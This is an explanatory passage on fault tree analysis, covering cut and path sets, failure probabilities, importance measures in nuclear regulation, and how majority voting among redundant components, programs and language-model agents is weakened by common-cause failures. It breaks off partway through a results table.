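- Many unlikely sets can add up. If 64 million sets each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, their probabilities would sum to 0.064. Vesely and colleagues warned in 1981 that analysts could not determine how much probability they had discarded. Later programs can put a limit on the error, and Stamatelatos and colleagues say that results are generally accurate to at least two significant figures, which is better than most of the data that go into them.
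- Order is only a rough guide to probability. In the fire protection system, keeping only sets of order one would discard the likeliest cause of failure.
- A set of high order may be much more likely than it looks if its failures share a cause. One technician who calibrates every sensor wrongly can disable them all. The *Reactor Safety Study* examined its larger sets separately for such common causes.
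- Maintenance can make a set effectively smaller. If one component in a set of order three is out for repair, the failure of the other two is enough.

### Path sets and prevention

A path set is a set of components that keeps the system working as long as they all work, whatever happens to the others. It is minimal if every component in it is needed. In the reactor's water supply, one minimal path set is the valve and pump A, and the other is the valve and pump B.

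Minimal path sets are the minimal cut sets of the success tree, so any algorithm that finds cut sets can find path sets too. They can also be worked out directly from the fault tree's minimal cut sets. To prevent the top event, at least one event in every minimal cut set must not occur. A minimal path set therefore includes at least one event from each minimal cut set, and removing any event from it would leave some cut set without one.

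*BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) gives an example about Covid-19 on construction sites. The virus is present if an infected worker joins the team and nobody detects the infection, or if the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails. These two pairs of events are the minimal cut sets. Choosing one event from each pair gives four minimal path sets. Reliable detection and reliable disinfection form one of them. Reliable detection alone is not enough, because the virus could still arrive on an object.

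In the computer, every path set must contain B and PS, since each is a cut set by itself. It must also contain C1 or C2, and at least two of the three memory units, because any two memory units form a cut set. With two choices of processor and three choices of memory pair, there are six minimal path sets, each with five components. Making the bus, the power supply and both processors perfectly reliable would not prevent system failure, because losing any two memory units would still be fatal.

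The structure function can be written in terms of either kind of set:

φ = OR over all minimal cut sets of (AND of the events in the set)

φ = AND over all minimal path sets of (OR of the events in the set).

Under the second formula, the system fails when every minimal path set has lost at least one component. We can use it to find cut sets from path sets, which is convenient for networks, where the path sets are routes from one point to another. *Fast-MCS* (2026) presents an open-source tool that does this. The tool repeatedly splits the collection of routes according to the component that occurs most often, then combines the results and removes any sets that are not minimal.

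Small path sets are useful to designers because improving a few components can make many cut sets less likely. Similarly, Stamatelatos and colleagues say that effective emergency procedures aim to recover at least one failure in each of the most important minimal cut sets.

### Fatal by structure and critical in a given state

A component failure is fatal by structure if it stops the system regardless of the state of the other components, as the failure of B or PS does. These failures are exactly the minimal cut sets of order one. Other failures can be fatal, but only when other components have already failed.

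*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) defines a basic event as critical in a given state if the system works in that state but would fail if the event also occurred. In the computer, which events are critical depends on which components have already failed.

| Components already failed | Failures that would now stop the computer |
|---|---|
| None | B, PS |
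| C1 | B, PS, C2 |
| M2 | B, PS, M1, M3 |
| C1 and M2 | B, PS, C2, M1, M3 |

In the last row, the computer is still running, but its five working components form a minimal path set, so any further failure would stop it. A user might not notice any difference between this state and one in which everything works.

While the system works, an event is critical if it is the only event in some minimal cut set that has not yet occurred. C2's failure becomes critical when C1 fails, because C2 is then the only component in {C1, C2} still working. If C2 also fails, repairing either processor would restart the computer. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) calls a component indispensable for functioning when its failure would stop the system, and indispensable for failure when its repair would restart the system.

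Some components are never critical. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) calls a component irrelevant if changing its state never changes the value of the structure function, whatever the states of the other components. A component is irrelevant exactly when it belongs to no minimal cut set. The paper uses a stricter definition of a coherent system, which also rules out irrelevant components.

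An event can appear in a fault tree and still be irrelevant. Caltais and colleagues give the example e₁ ∨ (e₁ ∧ e₂), which simplifies to e₁. The event e₂ makes no difference because it counts only in combination with e₁, which is enough to cause the failure alone. A masked failure, such as that of C1, also does nothing by itself, but C1 is relevant because it belongs to the minimal cut set {C1, C2}. Irrelevance is specific to a top event, so a component that is irrelevant to the loss of a spacecraft may be essential to its mission.

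Minimal cut sets describe how a system could fail, which is not always why it did fail. Caltais and colleagues discuss the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual bell when they see fish waiting at a lock. The lock operator can watch the camera too. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to respond.

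Suppose the electricity fails while the operator is watching but the public is not. The public's inattention is a potential cause of failure because it belongs to a minimal cut set. But not every failure in that set occurred, since the operator was watching, and an attentive public would not have opened the lock. Caltais and colleagues compare three definitions of an actual cause. Under one, the causes are the smallest sets of failures without which the system would have worked, which here means only the electricity failure. Under an older definition, the public's inattention counts as a cause in one version of the fault tree but not in another, although both have the same minimal cut sets. The older definition also covers cases where an intermediate event occurs without its listed causes, as it might if the analyst had left one out.

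## Failure probability and importance measures

Minimal cut sets show which combinations of failures are fatal, but not how likely those combinations are. To find the probability of the top event, the analyst assigns each basic event a probability over a fixed period, such as one mission, and combines these probabilities according to the tree's gates. For a component that fails at a constant rate λ, the probability of failing within time t is 1 − e^(−λt). A component that fails on average once in 1,000 hours therefore has about a 9.5% chance of failing within the first 100 hours.

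The simplest rules assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more or less likely. Redundant parts often violate this assumption because they share causes of failure.

### Probabilities at the gates

If the inputs to a gate are independent and have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the output has these probabilities:

| Gate | Probability of the output | If every input has probability 0.1 |
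|---|---|---|
| AND, two inputs | q₁q₂ | 0.01 |
| OR, two inputs | 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) | 0.19 |
| 2-out-of-3 | q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃ | 0.028 |

The rule for the OR gate subtracts the probability that no input occurs from 1. In the 2-out-of-3 rule, the first three terms each include the case in which all three inputs occur, so the last term subtracts the probability of that case twice to leave it counted once.

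For larger voting gates, Ruijters and Stoelinga recommend taking one input at a time. If the first input occurs, the gate needs k − 1 of the remaining inputs; otherwise it needs k of them. For the computer's memory, this gives 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028 again.

If no event is repeated, the analyst can apply these rules from the bottom of the tree to the top. In one of Ruijters and Stoelinga's examples, an AND gate has inputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so its output has probability 0.012. This output and another event of probability 0.1 feed an OR gate, so the top event has probability 1 − 0.988 × 0.9 = 0.1108.

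### Three results for the computer

Suppose each of the computer's seven components has a 0.1 probability of failing while the computer is in use. This is much too high for real hardware, but it makes the differences between methods easy to see.

The exact calculation starts from what the computer needs: the bus, the power supply, one processor and two memory units. These four requirements have no components in common, so their probabilities multiply:

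Q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.972 = 0.221,

where Q is the probability that the system fails.

A quicker method, called the rare-event approximation, is to add the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. The bus and the power supply contribute 0.1 each, and the four pairs contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 0.24. This is too high because the sum counts some states more than once. States in which both the bus and the power supply have failed, for example, are counted under {B} and again under {PS}.

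The third method applies the gate rules to the original tree as if every entry were a separate component. Each processor then has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.972 = 0.213 of being unable to compute. Multiplying the two probabilities at the AND gate gives 0.045, and combining that with the bus at the OR gate gives 0.141. This is far too low, because the processors share one power supply and one set of memory units.

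The two errors behave differently when components are more reliable:

| Method | Every component at 0.1 | Every component at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.221 | 0.002003 |
| Sum over minimal cut sets | 0.240 | 0.002004 |
| Repeated parts treated as separate | 0.141 | 0.001004 |

With reliable components, double failures are so rare that the rare-event sum is almost exact, and it slightly overestimates the failure probability. Treating repeated parts as separate still gives only half the correct failure probability, because it misses one of two single-point failures, so the system looks more reliable than it is.

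The sum can still be very inaccurate if cut sets are likely. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1. The sum is 1, which would mean that failure is certain, but the true probability of failure is 0.65.

### Correcting the double counting

Inclusion-exclusion removes the double counting step by step. For two cut sets, it is

P(C₁ or C₂) = P(C₁) + P(C₂) − P(C₁ and C₂).

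With more cut sets, the analyst adds the probabilities of the single sets, subtracts those of all pairs, adds those of all triples, and so on. A component that belongs to several sets counts only once in each product. The sets {M1, M2} and {M1, M3} both occur if memory units M1, M2 and M3 all fail, so the probability of this pair is 0.001, not 0.0001.

The running totals for the computer are 0.24, 0.2187, 0.22079, 0.220541, 0.2205533 and 0.2205532. They are alternately too high and too low, so an analyst who stops early knows that the answer is between the last two totals. The full calculation has 63 terms for six cut sets, and each additional cut set roughly doubles that number.

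Another shortcut treats the minimal cut sets as independent and calculates the chance that at least one occurs. This gives 1 − 0.9² × 0.99⁴ = 0.222 for the computer. The small error comes from the memory pairs, which share components. The result would be exact if no component belonged to more than one set.

A binary decision diagram avoids the problem because a system can follow only one route through it. In the reactor's water supply, where each component has a 0.1 probability of failing, three routes lead to system failure: both pumps fail (0.01), pump A and the valve fail while pump B works (0.009), or the valve fails while pump A works (0.09). These probabilities add up to exactly 0.109.

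### Five importance measures

An importance measure ranks components by their effect on the probability of system failure, Q, because Q alone does not show which component deserves attention. "Effect" can mean several things. The usual measures compare Q with Q₁, the probability of system failure given that the component has failed, and Q₀, the probability given that it works.

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
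|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Q₁ − Q₀ | How strongly does the system's failure probability depend on the component's? |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | Probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has occurred, given that the system has failed | How often is the component part of a fatal combination when the system fails? |
| Criticality importance, or fractional contribution | (Q − Q₀) / Q | What share of the failure probability would a perfect component remove? |
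| Risk achievement worth | Q₁ / Q | How many times likelier is system failure once the component has failed? |
| Risk reduction worth | Q / Q₀ | By what factor would a perfect component reduce the failure probability? |

For memory unit M1, Q₁ is the probability that the system fails given that M1 has failed. The failure of either remaining unit would then be fatal, so the memory is sufficient with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and Q₁ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.81 = 0.350. Q₀ is the same probability given that M1 works. The memory is then too small only if both other units fail, so Q₀ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.206. The Birnbaum importance of M1 is Q₁ − Q₀ = 0.144.

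| Measure | Bus or power supply | One memory unit | One processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | 1 | 0.350 | 0.291 |
| Q₀ | 0.134 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| Birnbaum | 0.866 | 0.144 | 0.079 |
| Fussell-Vesely | 0.453 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Fractional contribution | 0.393 | 0.065 | 0.036 |
| Risk achievement worth | 4.53 | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

All five measures rank the single-point failures highest. Memory units and processors both belong only to cut sets of order two, but a memory unit ranks above a processor because it is in two such sets and a processor is in one.

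The rankings agree here because every component has the same failure probability. Suppose the owner installs a much better bus, with a failure probability of 0.001. Its fractional contribution falls from 0.393 to 0.006, the lowest of any component, so improving it further would barely make the computer more reliable. But its risk achievement worth rises to 7.42, making it one of the parts most worth protecting, because a broken bus still stops the computer and the computer's overall failure probability is now lower.

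In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk reduction worth to help choose improvements, and risk achievement worth to help decide which features most need maintenance and reliability checks.

### Birnbaum importance and critical states

The Birnbaum measure is named after the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. It does not depend on how reliable the component itself is. To see why, split the system's failure probability according to whether the component, with failure probability q, has failed:

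Q = q × Q₁ + (1 − q) × Q₀ = Q₀ + q × (Q₁ − Q₀).

Q₁ and Q₀ do not depend on q, because each is calculated with the component's state fixed. Q is therefore a linear function of q, and its slope is the Birnbaum importance. For the bus, Q = 0.134 + 0.866q. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces Q from 0.221 to 0.143, but the slope remains 0.866.

Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the states of the other components make this one critical. In a coherent system, for any given state of the others, the component's failure either leaves the structure function unchanged or changes it from 0 to 1. The average change, Q₁ − Q₀, is therefore the probability that the others are in a state where the component's failure changes the function.

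We can check the computer's figures by calculating the probability that a component is critical. Processor 1 is critical if the bus, the power supply and the memory work and processor 2 has failed, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.972 × 0.1 = 0.079. For M1 to be critical, exactly one of the other two memory units must have failed, which has a probability of 0.18. Multiplying this by the probabilities that the bus, the power supply and at least one processor work gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.18 = 0.144.

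If no failure probabilities are available, the analyst can count states instead. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe this structural version, the share of all states in which a component is critical. This gives the same result as setting every failure probability to one half. For each component of the computer, the other six have 64 possible states. The bus is critical in 12 of them, a memory unit in 6 and a processor in 4, so the order is the same as before.

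Birnbaum importance can rank redundant parts in a surprising order. Rausand shows in *Component Importance* that the least reliable component ranks highest when all components must work, but the most reliable one ranks highest when any one is enough. For example, if two parallel pumps have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, the worse pump is critical only when the better one has failed, so its Birnbaum importance is 0.01, while the better pump's is 0.1.

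The owner should not necessarily improve the better pump, because the Birnbaum measure compares equal absolute reductions, and lowering a failure probability by 0.001 is much harder from 0.01 than from 0.1. Halving either pump's failure probability would have the same effect on the system, so fractional contribution ranks the pumps equally. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, note that the Birnbaum measure does not depend on the component's own failure probability and that this may be a weakness.

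Birnbaum importance is still useful when data are poor. Rausand suggests calculating it from rough estimates, then spending most of the effort on better data for the components that score highest.

### Two measures under one name

Fussell-Vesely importance and fractional contribution are easy to confuse. The bus's Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that it has failed given that the computer has failed, which is 0.1 / 0.221 = 0.453. In some of these failures, another cut set has also occurred. For example, the power supply may be down as well, so a new bus would not restart the computer. Such overlaps make up 0.061 of all computer failures, and subtracting them leaves the bus's fractional contribution, 0.393.

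Haugen and Rausand interpret the smaller number as the probability that the component caused the failure, given that the system has failed. If it did, repairing it would restart the system, so the measure is useful for deciding what to repair first. The fractional contributions need not add up to one, and the computer's seven add up to 1.05. For example, if both processors have failed and everything else works, repairing either would restart the system, so this failure counts towards both.

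Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, report that people sometimes use the terms "Fussell-Vesely importance" and "fractional contribution" interchangeably. They explain the difference with three events, any two of which are fatal, as in the computer's memory. If all three have occurred, event A belongs to two cut sets that have occurred, so the state counts towards A's Fussell-Vesely importance. But the other two events are fatal without A, so making A less likely would not prevent this failure. With every probability at 0.1 and the memory considered alone, A has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.679 and a fractional contribution of 0.643. Doubling A's probability would raise the memory's failure probability by 64.3%.

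The two measures are equal under the rare-event approximation, which ignores overlaps. For the bus, both are 0.1 / 0.24 = 0.417. This may be why the names became mixed up, and the distinction matters little when failures are rare. Bäckström and colleagues recommend fractional contribution because it has a clear meaning, works with exact methods and extends to groups of components. They would keep Fussell-Vesely for quick approximations and comparisons with older results.

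Ruijters and Stoelinga use a third version, which defines the measure as the probability that the component has failed, given that the system has. The value for the bus stays the same, but the value for a processor is 0.132 instead of 0.045, because this version includes system failures in which the processor was broken but played no part. Even a component with no effect on the system would score 0.1. Anyone comparing published values therefore has to check the formula as well as the name.

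### The ceiling on risk achievement worth

Risk achievement worth, Q₁ / Q, cannot exceed 1 / Q, because Q₁ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. For the computer, the maximum is 1 / 0.221 = 4.53, and the bus and the power supply both reach it. In a coherent system the measure also cannot fall below 1. If the system has a failure probability of 0.5, its components therefore score between 1, for an irrelevant component, and 2, for a fatal one. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁵, the range is 1 to 100,000.

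Every single-point failure has the maximum risk achievement worth, so the measure cannot distinguish between them. Laitonen and Niemelä show this in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* with a pipeline, a valve and a pump, all of which must work. Their failure probabilities are 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², and the system's is 0.0101. All three have a risk achievement worth of 98.9, although the pump causes nearly all the failures.

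Laitonen and Niemelä, who work for Finland's nuclear regulator, then recalculate the figures as they improve the system. First they add a second valve and a better pump in parallel with the originals, which lowers the system's failure probability to 2.11 × 10⁻⁵. The pipeline is unchanged, but its risk achievement worth rises from 98.9 to 47,400, while its Birnbaum importance stays at 1.

Next they make the pipeline ten times as reliable, and finally they do the same for the second pump. This last step raises the second pump's risk achievement worth from about 830 to about 3,300. If "high risk" meant a risk achievement worth above 1,000 and a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.1, making the pump more reliable would move it into that category.

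These effects arise because the measures are relative. When Q falls, every ratio with Q in the denominator can rise, even for parts that nobody has touched. Using two relative measures together does not solve the problem. From the formulas above,

risk achievement worth = 1 + fractional contribution × (1 / q − 1).

For the bus, this is 1 + 0.393 × 9 = 4.53. If you know the component's failure probability, you can calculate either measure from the other. Laitonen and Niemelä call the quantity in this formula Fussell-Vesely, another example of the mixed-up names.

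They recommend plotting Birnbaum importance against the component's failure probability instead. Birnbaum importance shows how much protection remains if the component fails. The product of the two is the absolute amount of risk that a perfect component would remove. With the new valve and pump in place, this product is about 10⁻⁵ for the pipeline and for each pump, so all three deserve similar attention, even though the pipeline's risk achievement worth is very high.

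### Thresholds in nuclear regulation

US nuclear plants must follow special rules for equipment that regulations class as safety-related. These rules, which the Federal Register (2004) calls "special treatment requirements", are meant to give greater assurance that the equipment will work. The NRC later allowed plants to relax them for components of low safety significance, which made it necessary to identify those components.

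A 2005 draft guideline from NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, uses importance measures as a first filter. The measures refer mainly to the frequency of damage to the reactor core. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant category if it meets any of these criteria:

- Its Fussell-Vesely importance, added up over all its failure modes, is above 0.005.
- The highest risk achievement worth of its individual failure modes is above 2.
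- The highest risk achievement worth of any common-cause failure that includes it is above 20.

The third threshold is higher because a common-cause failure disables two or more redundant parts at once. In the guideline's example, valve A can fail to open, fail to stay closed, or be out for maintenance, and it can also fail together with valves B and C. None of these events has a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.004, but their importances add up to 0.0108. The valve's own risk achievement worth is only 1.7, while that of all three valves failing together is 54. The valve is therefore a candidate on two grounds, its total Fussell-Vesely importance and the risk achievement worth of the common-cause failure.

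Before treating components below the thresholds as unimportant, analysts repeat the calculation with higher and lower probabilities for human errors and common-cause failures, and with no equipment out for maintenance, and an expert panel then reviews the results. If a pessimistic estimate of one hazard, such as flooding inside the plant, dominates the total, the guideline also requires a calculation without that hazard, because a large total can make everything else look insignificant.

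Truncation can also understate a component's importance. Suppose the core damage frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year, and the software discards a cut set with a frequency of 10⁻¹¹, which hardly affects the total. If one component in that set has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, its failure would raise the set's frequency to 10⁻⁵ and double the total. The component's risk achievement worth should therefore be about 2, but a calculation from the shortened list would give about 1. NEI's remedy is to solve the whole model again with the component failed.

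These thresholds suit systems that rarely fail. All seven components of the example computer would count as significant under them, since even a processor has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.045.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades. According to Power Magazine, the package includes wider use of risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements.

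### The safeguards committee's objections

In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already warned the NRC about relying on such rankings. Its letter of 11 February 2000 called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and set out three limitations.

Analysts usually calculate importance for single components, which can mislead when a decision may affect a whole group. For example, if cheaper maintenance doubled the failure probability of one of the computer's processors to 0.2, the computer's failure probability would rise by 0.0079. Adding the separate increases for both processors gives 0.0157. But if the same decision affected both, the actual increase would be 0.0236, half as much again, because each processor is the other's backup. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe joint importance measures that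 give extra weight to such pairs, but these cover only two components at a time.

The measures also depend on the scope and quality of the risk model. The committee warned that incomplete treatment of fires, human performance or periods when the reactor is shut down would distort them. Omitting one component can also change the measures for others. If the analyst left the power supply out of the computer's tree, the fractional contribution of the bus would rise from 0.393 to 0.718.

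The committee's remaining objection was to the thresholds. In one scheme it cited, a component was highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2, or if either the first measure was above 0.1 or the second was above 100. Other schemes used different numbers, and some plants gave more weight to one measure than the other. Nobody knew how these choices affected the frequency of core damage or of a large early release of radioactive material. A component's classification can depend on whether it must exceed both thresholds or only one. Judged by its own failures, NEI's valve A would not be highly significant in the scheme the committee cited, because its risk achievement worth is below 2, but it passes NEI's test on Fussell-Vesely importance alone.

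The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred to calculate directly how a decision would change the frequencies of core damage and large early releases. It recognised that this was difficult for special treatment requirements, because nobody had quantified how much they improved reliability. For such cases, it wanted the expert panel to know the limits of the chosen method and to see sensitivity analyses, results from alternative methods, and estimates of the effect on both frequencies. It also recommended a project to identify the limits of each approach and write guidance for the panels.

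Top Event Prevention Analysis, an alternative that some plants were already using, does not rely on importance measures. It selects components from success paths, or path sets. Each of the computer's minimal path sets includes a processor, whereas a ranking of single components could place both processors last and leave neither protected. The committee agreed that Top Event Prevention Analysis might offer desirable defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection.

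## Why redundancy masks some failures and not others

If one of the example computer's processors breaks down, the other carries on. A component that keeps running but gives wrong results is harder to handle, because a wrong result can look like a right one. The usual protection is to run several copies and take a majority vote, as the model does with its three answers about the growth of town X.

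A majority vote among redundant copies masks a wrong answer only if most of the copies answer the same question correctly. If the copies share the causes of their errors, most of them are unlikely to be right often enough. Even a correct majority doesn't help if the voting step itself fails.

### A majority on the same question

Suppose three copies are each wrong on 10% of questions, and any that miss the same question give the same wrong answer. The vote's error rate then depends on how their errors overlap.

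| Where the errors fall | Share of questions the vote gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Never two on the same question | 0% |
| Independently of one another | 2.8% |
| All three always on the same questions | 10% |
| Always exactly two on the same question | 15% |

The 2.8% comes from the two-out-of-three formula. In the last row, the three copies give 30 wrong answers over 100 questions. These fall in pairs on 15 questions, so the vote is wrong 15% of the time, more often than any single copy, which is wrong 10% of the time. Testing each copy separately would show 90% correct in all four cases.

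Two copies can also be wrong in different ways. If the three figures for town X are 12%, 9% and 15%, none has a majority, and the outcome depends on what the system does next. It might repeat the query, pick a figure at random or report that it has no answer.

### The voting step can fail too

The final result is wrong if the voter fails or if at least two copies are wrong, so the fault tree needs an OR gate. Let v be the probability that the voter fails and Φ the probability that at least two copies are wrong. If voter failures are independent of the copies' errors, the failure probability is

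v + (1 − v)Φ.

The voter that compares redundant copies is a single-point failure, so the system's failure probability cannot fall below the voter's, however many copies there are. If three independent copies are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote fails 2.8% of the time with a perfect voter and 3.8% of the time with a voter that fails 1% of the time. If the voter fails more than about 7.4% of the time, using one copy without a vote is safer.

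Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, examined whether a machine can be reliable if all its parts sometimes fail, including those that take the votes. The lectures appeared in print in 1956. They deal with signals that are either 0 or 1. If a voter receives three independent signals that are each wrong with probability η, and flips its own output with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

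ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The factor is 1 − 2ε, not 1 − ε, because a flip also turns a wrong majority back into a right output.

Suppose each voter errs with probability ε = 1/200 and each signal is wrong with probability η = 0.1. One vote among three signals lowers the error probability from 0.1 to 0.033. Feeding the outputs of three such voters, each with its own three signals, into another voter lowers it to 0.008, and a further round lowers it to about 0.005. More rounds cannot bring it below 0.005, because the last voter errs once in 200 times. Each round also triples the number of copies. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting does not help, and the error probability approaches 1/2.

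Von Neumann's other scheme sends each signal along a large bundle of lines. The bundle stands for 1 if nearly all its lines carry a 1, and for 0 if very few do, so no single line or voter decides the result.

In 1962, Lyons analysed computers with triplicated modules, ranging from a single adder to a complete computer, and allowed for imperfect voting circuits. Designers can also triplicate the voters between modules, so that a broken voter spoils only one of the three signals entering the next stage. But if the machine has to deliver one result, the final component that produces it remains a single-point failure.

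Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers. When the answers are sentences, the voter has to determine whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. If another language model does this, v may no longer be small.

### One cause, several failures

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 flying from Denver to Philadelphia, lost its tail engine. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to power its flight controls. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, parts of the engine's fan broke up and flew out with enough force to disable all three systems. The Federal Aviation Administration's account, *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, explains that the debris could damage all three because they were in the tail section. The crew, barely able to control the aircraft by varying the thrust of the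 remaining engines, reached Sioux City, Iowa, where it crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died.

The engine burst alone disabled all three hydraulic systems. A fault tree that treated the loss of each system as a separate basic event would contain a minimal cut set of order three, which would make the design look very safe. An analyst has to know where the hydraulic lines run, as well as what they do, to find the single event that can disable them all.

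This was a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate components fail from one shared cause. If the analyst knows the cause, they can add it to the tree as a repeated event, like the computer's power supply. For causes that nobody has listed individually, analysts often use the beta-factor model, which appears in the international safety standard IEC 61508. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the copies at once, and that the rest are independent.

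If each of two copies fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is approximately

βq + [(1 − β)q]².

The first term represents the shared cause, and the second represents two separate failures. The table shows the probability that every copy fails when q = 0.01.

| Number of copies | β = 0 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
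| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

Without shared causes, each extra copy makes total failure a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.1, the second copy makes it only about nine times less likely, and further copies barely reduce the probability. In the tree for the example computer, a shared cause that disables both processors would be a new minimal cut set of order one, alongside {C1, C2}.

The same reasoning applies to the question about towns. Suppose each answer about X is wrong with probability 0.1, and half of these errors come from an outdated web page that makes all three attempts wrong. The vote is then wrong with probability 0.058, about twice the 0.028 that independent errors would give.

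The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy, although a real one may disable two out of three. The value of β is also hard to estimate, because a reliable system has few common-cause failures to count. But even a rough value is better than leaving shared causes out.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, calculates that voting among five AI agents, each wrong 5% of the time, reduces the error rate to 0.11%. With up to 13 agents, the calculated rate falls to 3.4 errors per million. These figures assume that the agents err independently. If a tenth of each agent's errors had a cause that misled every agent in the same way, at least 5,000 answers per million would be wrong, however many agents voted.

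### Independently written programs

Running the same program on three computers protects against broken hardware but not against mistakes in the program, since all three copies contain them. N-version programming tries to solve this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Its advocates assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

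Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same specification, wrote in Pascal, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes.

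They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each program produced 241 values per input, and any difference from the reference values counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

But on 1,255 inputs, at least two of the 27 programs failed together. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a z-statistic of 100.51, above the 2.33 needed for 99% confidence.

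The researchers found 45 mistakes in the programs, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. In another, programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees or 180 degrees, when they needed to test for both. Shared teaching does not seem to explain the common mistakes, since they involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer also made some of them.

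Knight and Leveson considered their specification sound, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Suppose, for example, that all programs get the same 90% of inputs right, but each has an independent 50% chance of failing on each of the other 10%, the hard inputs. Each program then fails on 5% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% predicted by multiplying their overall failure rates. A majority vote among three programs is wrong on half of the hard inputs, or 5% of the total, so it is no better than one program. If each program failed on 80% of the hard inputs, the vote would fail on about 90% of them, which is worse than one program.

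More generally, if f is the probability that a program fails on a given input, two programs fail together with probability

(average of f)² + variance of f.

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Separate teams are therefore not enough to make failures independent, even if the teams share no textbooks or habits.

Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works. It also said that a different problem might give a different result.

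Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs from different agents and in different languages failed on the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

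Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged only about 173 failures. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups, but the worst groups still failed 419 times. A vote can remove a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three make the same mistake, they outvote the program that is right.

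### Three models and a chemical database

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied this kind of analysis to a system of language models that looks up a chemical in the European Chemicals Agency's database and returns its official hazard statements. One agent finds the chemical's page, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the statements from the images. The researchers triplicated only the third agent, using GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They gave all three models the same saved pages and took a separate majority vote on each hazard statement.

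The test covered nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Each model read each page ten times, for a total of 270 calls, three of which the researchers excluded because of server errors. An answer was correct only if its set of statements matched the agency's exactly.

| | Failures on two substances with one statement | Failures on seven substances with several | Estimated failure probability |
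|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
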